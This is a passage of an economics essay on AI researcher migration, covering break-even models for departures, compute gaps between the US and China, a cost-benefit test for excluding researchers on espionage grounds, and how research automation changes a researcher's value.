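The growth figures are percentage changes in the growth rate, so a 4% increase means growing by about 1.30% a year instead of 1.25%. Welfare counts what people consume over time and gives less weight to later years. By that measure, Europe gains from the tax cut even though it slows European growth in the long run. More American H-1B visas leave Europe worse off, although they eventually raise its growth. The often-quoted finding that more of these visas would help both sides holds only in the distant future, because European growth is still about 2% lower after 25 years.

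In the model, growth is highest when inventors gather in one economy, no matter which, because talented people learn most from each other. A larger tax cut could make Europe the leader and raise growth in both economies.

### One departure, worked through

Prato's estimates also give a simple test of when a departure pays for itself. Suppose a migrant's output is 1 a year at home and 1.33 abroad. Each of *n* collaborators left behind also produces 1, and the move raises that to 1.16. The changes are:

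origin country: 0.16*n* − 1

host country: +1.33

gap between them: 2.33 − 0.16*n*

The origin country needs about six collaborators (1 ÷ 0.16) to break even and about fifteen (2.33 ÷ 0.16) to keep the gap from growing.

This calculation assumes that both percentages are effects of the move, that collaborators are as productive as the migrant was, that nobody fills the vacancy at home, and that the migrant neither teaches nor displaces anyone in the host country.

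It also assumes that the migrant never returns. The next table covers the 20 years after the move, with some migrants going home each year. Their output then drops back to 1, while their collaborators keep the 16% gain.

| Share of migrants returning each year | Average years abroad | Collaborators for the origin to break even | Collaborators to keep the gap unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6.3 | 14.6 |
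| 1.7% | 17 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| 5% | 13 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| 13.5% | 7 | 2.2 | 5.1 |

The 13.5% return rate comes from inventors in Prato's patent data. The 1.7% yearly rate comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 10% of Chinese-educated AI researchers in America went to China over six years. Because inventors return about eight times as often, a result based on them makes migration look better for the origin country than it probably is in AI. Prato's model adds to this bias, since 23.9% of its migrants return each year. The thresholds in the last row also depend on how much returnees produce at home. If they kept producing 1.33, the thresholds would fall to about one and four.

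The 855 European migrants left 12,627 co-inventors behind, or about 15 each. On the average estimates, that is almost exactly enough to keep the gap unchanged. On the estimates for Europeans alone, the thresholds rise to 9 co-inventors per migrant for Europe to gain and 21 for the gap to stay unchanged. Europe would therefore still gain from a typical departure but would fall further behind.

Even that sum is probably too generous to Europe. The 12,627 co-inventors have only 20,073 yearly records in the years around the move. Anyone with fewer than two records can't show a change, so the measured gain describes those who invent more regularly and may not apply to all 15. Prato's full model is also less favourable to Europe than the simple sum. In it, about 5% of European inventors live in America, and Europe innovates about 3% less than it would without migration. This is probably because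 each emigrant teaches fewer people in the model, where inventors have a useful meeting only about once in 20 years.

### When the other country is a rival

Europe can benefit from American growth without caring who leads. But the United States and China each treat the other's frontier AI capability as a threat, so their governments care about the second threshold, about fifteen collaborators. This creates a dilemma mainly for the follower, which may have to choose between increasing its output and narrowing the gap. The leader increases both its output and its lead by admitting researchers, at least before accounting for espionage.

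In frontier AI, a researcher who moves to a country with ten times as much compute per head produces about 2.8 times as much there under Tadepalli's formula, rather than 1.33 times. The number of collaborators needed to keep the gap unchanged then rises from 15 to 24. If secrecy also cuts each collaborator's gain from 16% to 4%, keeping the gap unchanged takes 95 collaborators and the origin country needs 25 to break even, but few researchers have that many close collaborators.

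Prato notes that the model assumes knowledge can cross borders freely, which may not hold in industries with strong security concerns. How well this assumption holds in AI is disputed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that insights rarely stay in one company or country because staff turnover is high. It also points out that trade secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. This is a good argument that people who change jobs take knowledge with them, but it doesn't show that those who stay abroad teach their old colleagues much.

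Politics may weaken the contact further. A researcher quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers do so less, and says that "the tacit layer" stops moving.

In Prato's model, by contrast, faster copying brings the follower closer to the leader for any given difference in innovation. The follower there closes about 1% of the gap a year, whereas DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI did. A departure that widened the gap between two car industries for decades might matter for only a year or two in AI, though that could still be long enough to worry a defence ministry.

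### What returnees can do without chips

Sweden's early computer weather forecasts depended on both a returning scientist and a fast machine. The meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby went home in 1947 after two decades in America. Sweden soon built BESK, one of the fastest computers of its day, and in 1954 became the first country to make routine forecasts by computer. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) uses Rossby's return, along with the emigration of Japanese students to America, to show how a few talented people influenced where the field developed.

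Under Tadepalli's formula, an AI researcher who returns home without extra chips adds only about 55% of what an average colleague produces, just as any other new hire would. By the same reasoning, a country short of chips loses only about 55% of an average researcher's output when a researcher leaves.

The formula assumes that people can partly make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested this assumption using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, and its two models produced opposite results. In the basic model, compute and researchers were strong substitutes, so skilled returnees could compensate for a shortage of chips. The other model accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments and showed almost no scope for substitution, so returnees would add little until more chips arrived. The data cover too few companies,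 and are too patchy on pay and research compute, to show which model is right.

Chinese developers mostly describe compute as their main constraint. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes the minutes of a talk in which Liang Wenfeng reportedly named compute as the main gap with America. According to the minutes, even the difference in talent stems from the gap in compute, and DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about one-twentieth of their compute.

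If that fraction is right, Tadepalli's formula implies that DeepSeek would need nearly 12 times as many researchers as an American rival to match the rival's pace by hiring alone, which is more than any returnee programme could supply. But the formula leaves out copying, which is how a company with so little compute can stay within 18 months of the leaders.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended the funding round days after the comments spread.

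Other Chinese researchers have said similar things in public. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that America had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translation of the event, Lin says that serving customers uses most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount into next-generation research. According to Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, Lin saw a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years.

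These speakers had something to gain from stressing chips. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst who thought they were lobbying Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia's chips. But people competing for investment don't usually volunteer that they expect to lose.

At the same summit, Tencent's Yao Shunyu instead emphasized China's possible shortage of people willing to bet on unproven ideas, such as models that keep learning after training. He said Chinese teams can generally reproduce a method within months once somebody has proved it can work. If he is right, a returnee who knows last year's American methods saves a Chinese laboratory a few months, while one who can start a new line of research is worth far more. Yao blamed the shortage partly on the business environment, which a returnee can't easily change.

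### Training at home

China's dependence on returnees is also falling because its companies train people themselves. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that technical jobs at Chinese AI companies required 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 years at American ones. The Chinese figure rises to 3.4 years if it includes only advertisements that state a number. Nearly 20% of the Chinese companies' open engineering jobs were for students or recent graduates.

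American companies can require more experience partly because other employers, at home and abroad, have already trained the applicants. This works well as long as experienced people keep arriving. A Chinese company that hires graduates has to train them, but it can keep doing so even if migration stops in either direction.

According to *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026), the Hoover Institution concluded from the DeepSeek data that visa curbs and export controls can't close America's talent gap with China by themselves, because China now produces frontier researchers who have never been abroad. This is sound for visas, since visa curbs don't affect researchers who weren't going to move to the US. But export controls restrict compute, so they can limit what home-trained researchers achieve even if they don't reduce their number.

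A country with few experienced teams, such as India, has more difficulty starting to train AI researchers at home, because someone has to teach the first graduates how to run large training jobs.

### The espionage trade-off

The same kind of accounting applies to the decision to exclude a researcher on security grounds. Exclusion makes sense only if the loss it prevents is larger than the loss it causes:

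*p* × *L* > *W* + *q* × *G*

- *p* is the yearly chance that the researcher would pass valuable secrets to a rival state.
- *L* is the loss if that happens, counting only what the rival couldn't have got by hacking or by its own research.
- *W* is the work the host country gives up, beyond what a replacement would do.
- *q* is the chance that the excluded researcher goes to work for the rival.
- *G* is what the rival gains from that work.

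*L* and *G* have to be measured the same way. A thief who copies a model leaves the owner's copy in place, so much of the harm is the rival's gain. A government that counts the rival's gain from theft must also count its gain from hiring the person.

*G* is larger for a senior employee than for a student. An engineer forced out after five years at a frontier company may legally use general skills learned there for a new employer in Beijing. A student who never got a visa doesn't have that experience, though the host country loses any work the student might have done there.

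Suppose the researcher is worth $2 million a year more than a replacement, and has a 50% chance of joining a rival, which would gain the same amount. The right-hand side is then $3 million a year.

| Loss from one theft | Yearly risk at which exclusion starts to pay |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 1 in 17 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 333 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 3,333 |

For people born in China, the Cato Institute's count of spies gave a yearly risk of about 1 in 210,000, or 1 in 2,100 if the authorities catch only one spy in a hundred. The lower risk is far too small to justify exclusion in any of the table's cases. The higher risk would justify exclusion from a job where a single theft costs $10 billion, but not from one where it costs $1 billion.

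The hardest cases therefore depend mainly on *p*, which is unknown. An employer can estimate a researcher's contribution to within a factor of perhaps ten, and it knows which files each job gives access to. But the two estimates of *p* differ by a factor of 100, and the risk among people with access to valuable secrets could be higher than either estimate.

For most jobs, the answer doesn't require knowing *p*. *L* is small for a university researcher who publishes everything, so no plausible risk would justify excluding them. For the few people who can copy a frontier model, even a small *p* may matter, unless the employer lowers *L* by restricting their access.

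### When AI systems do the research

All these calculations treat a researcher's value as fixed, but AI systems do a growing share of AI research. This could make a researcher worth much more or much less, depending on what is left for people to do.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers a way to think about these gains and losses. Its model divides AI research into many tasks that depend on one another. Some can be done by either people or AI systems running on compute, and the rest only by people. As the technology improves, the share that only people can do shrinks.

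Suppose a project takes ten weeks of a researcher's time, and AI systems learn to do nine of those weeks' work almost instantly. In a country with enough compute to automate all nine weeks, a researcher can now finish ten projects in ten weeks instead of one. In a country with only enough compute to automate half of the nine weeks, each project still takes 5.5 weeks of human time, so the researcher finishes about 1.8. Before automation, moving between these countries made no difference to the researcher's output. After it, the researcher produces 5.5 times as much in the country with more compute.

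Partial automation could therefore make the leading countries more attractive to researchers and make each researcher who moves there more valuable to them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises a similar concern about science in general, because scientists who direct AI agents need compute to run them, and institutions already have very unequal access to it.

The advantage from an extra researcher lasts only while some of the work still needs a person. Once AI systems can do all of it, another researcher adds almost nothing, and a country's capability depends on chips, models and money.

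Evidence from 2026 shows that research automation is moving quickly. *TasteVal* (2026) reports that agents are now nearly as cost-effective as expert researchers on optimization tasks close to the frontier. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), groups of agents given a topic or a whole field produced notes, paper drafts, proofs and code within a few weeks. The researchers estimated that they would need months to review it all.

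That backlog is also the best evidence that people still matter. The same paper cites a survey of 637 American and British scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that saved time checking its output. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, concludes that people increasingly verify, steer and diversify the work instead of producing it. It warns that a polished AI-written paper can hide mistakes that show up only in the code and experiment records.

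Computers can already verify formal proofs, and agents can review other agents' work, so checking may not remain a human job. But a training experiment is harder to check than a proof, because a result from a small model may not hold in a large one. Spotting such failures takes the judgement that Anthropic described as the remaining human advantage and *TasteVal* calls *research taste*. As *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out, this judgement is hard to teach, so for now it makes a few experienced people more valuable even as AI replaces much of their junior colleagues' work.

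Automation could also change what a country loses when a researcher leaves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that experts create the data that AI systems use to automate them. An engineer who works through an AI assistant leaves behind a record of which experiments failed and why. If the company trains its models on that record, it keeps part of what the engineer knew. The host country then loses less when the engineer leaves, though the new employer may gain just as much.

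The same paper warns that companies may stop hiring beginners, who learn judgement by doing the work that AI now does. American laboratories, which already ask for far more experience than Chinese ones, would be the first to run short of experienced people. They could recruit more of them from abroad, but only if other countries still trained them and let them leave.

For the next few years, partial automation will probably make compute-rich countries gain more from each exceptional researcher and less from each additional ordinary one. The effect of automation over Prato's 25-year horizon is much harder to predict. A student who began a doctorate in 2026 would finish around 2031, and by then AI systems may do most of the research the student came to learn to do.
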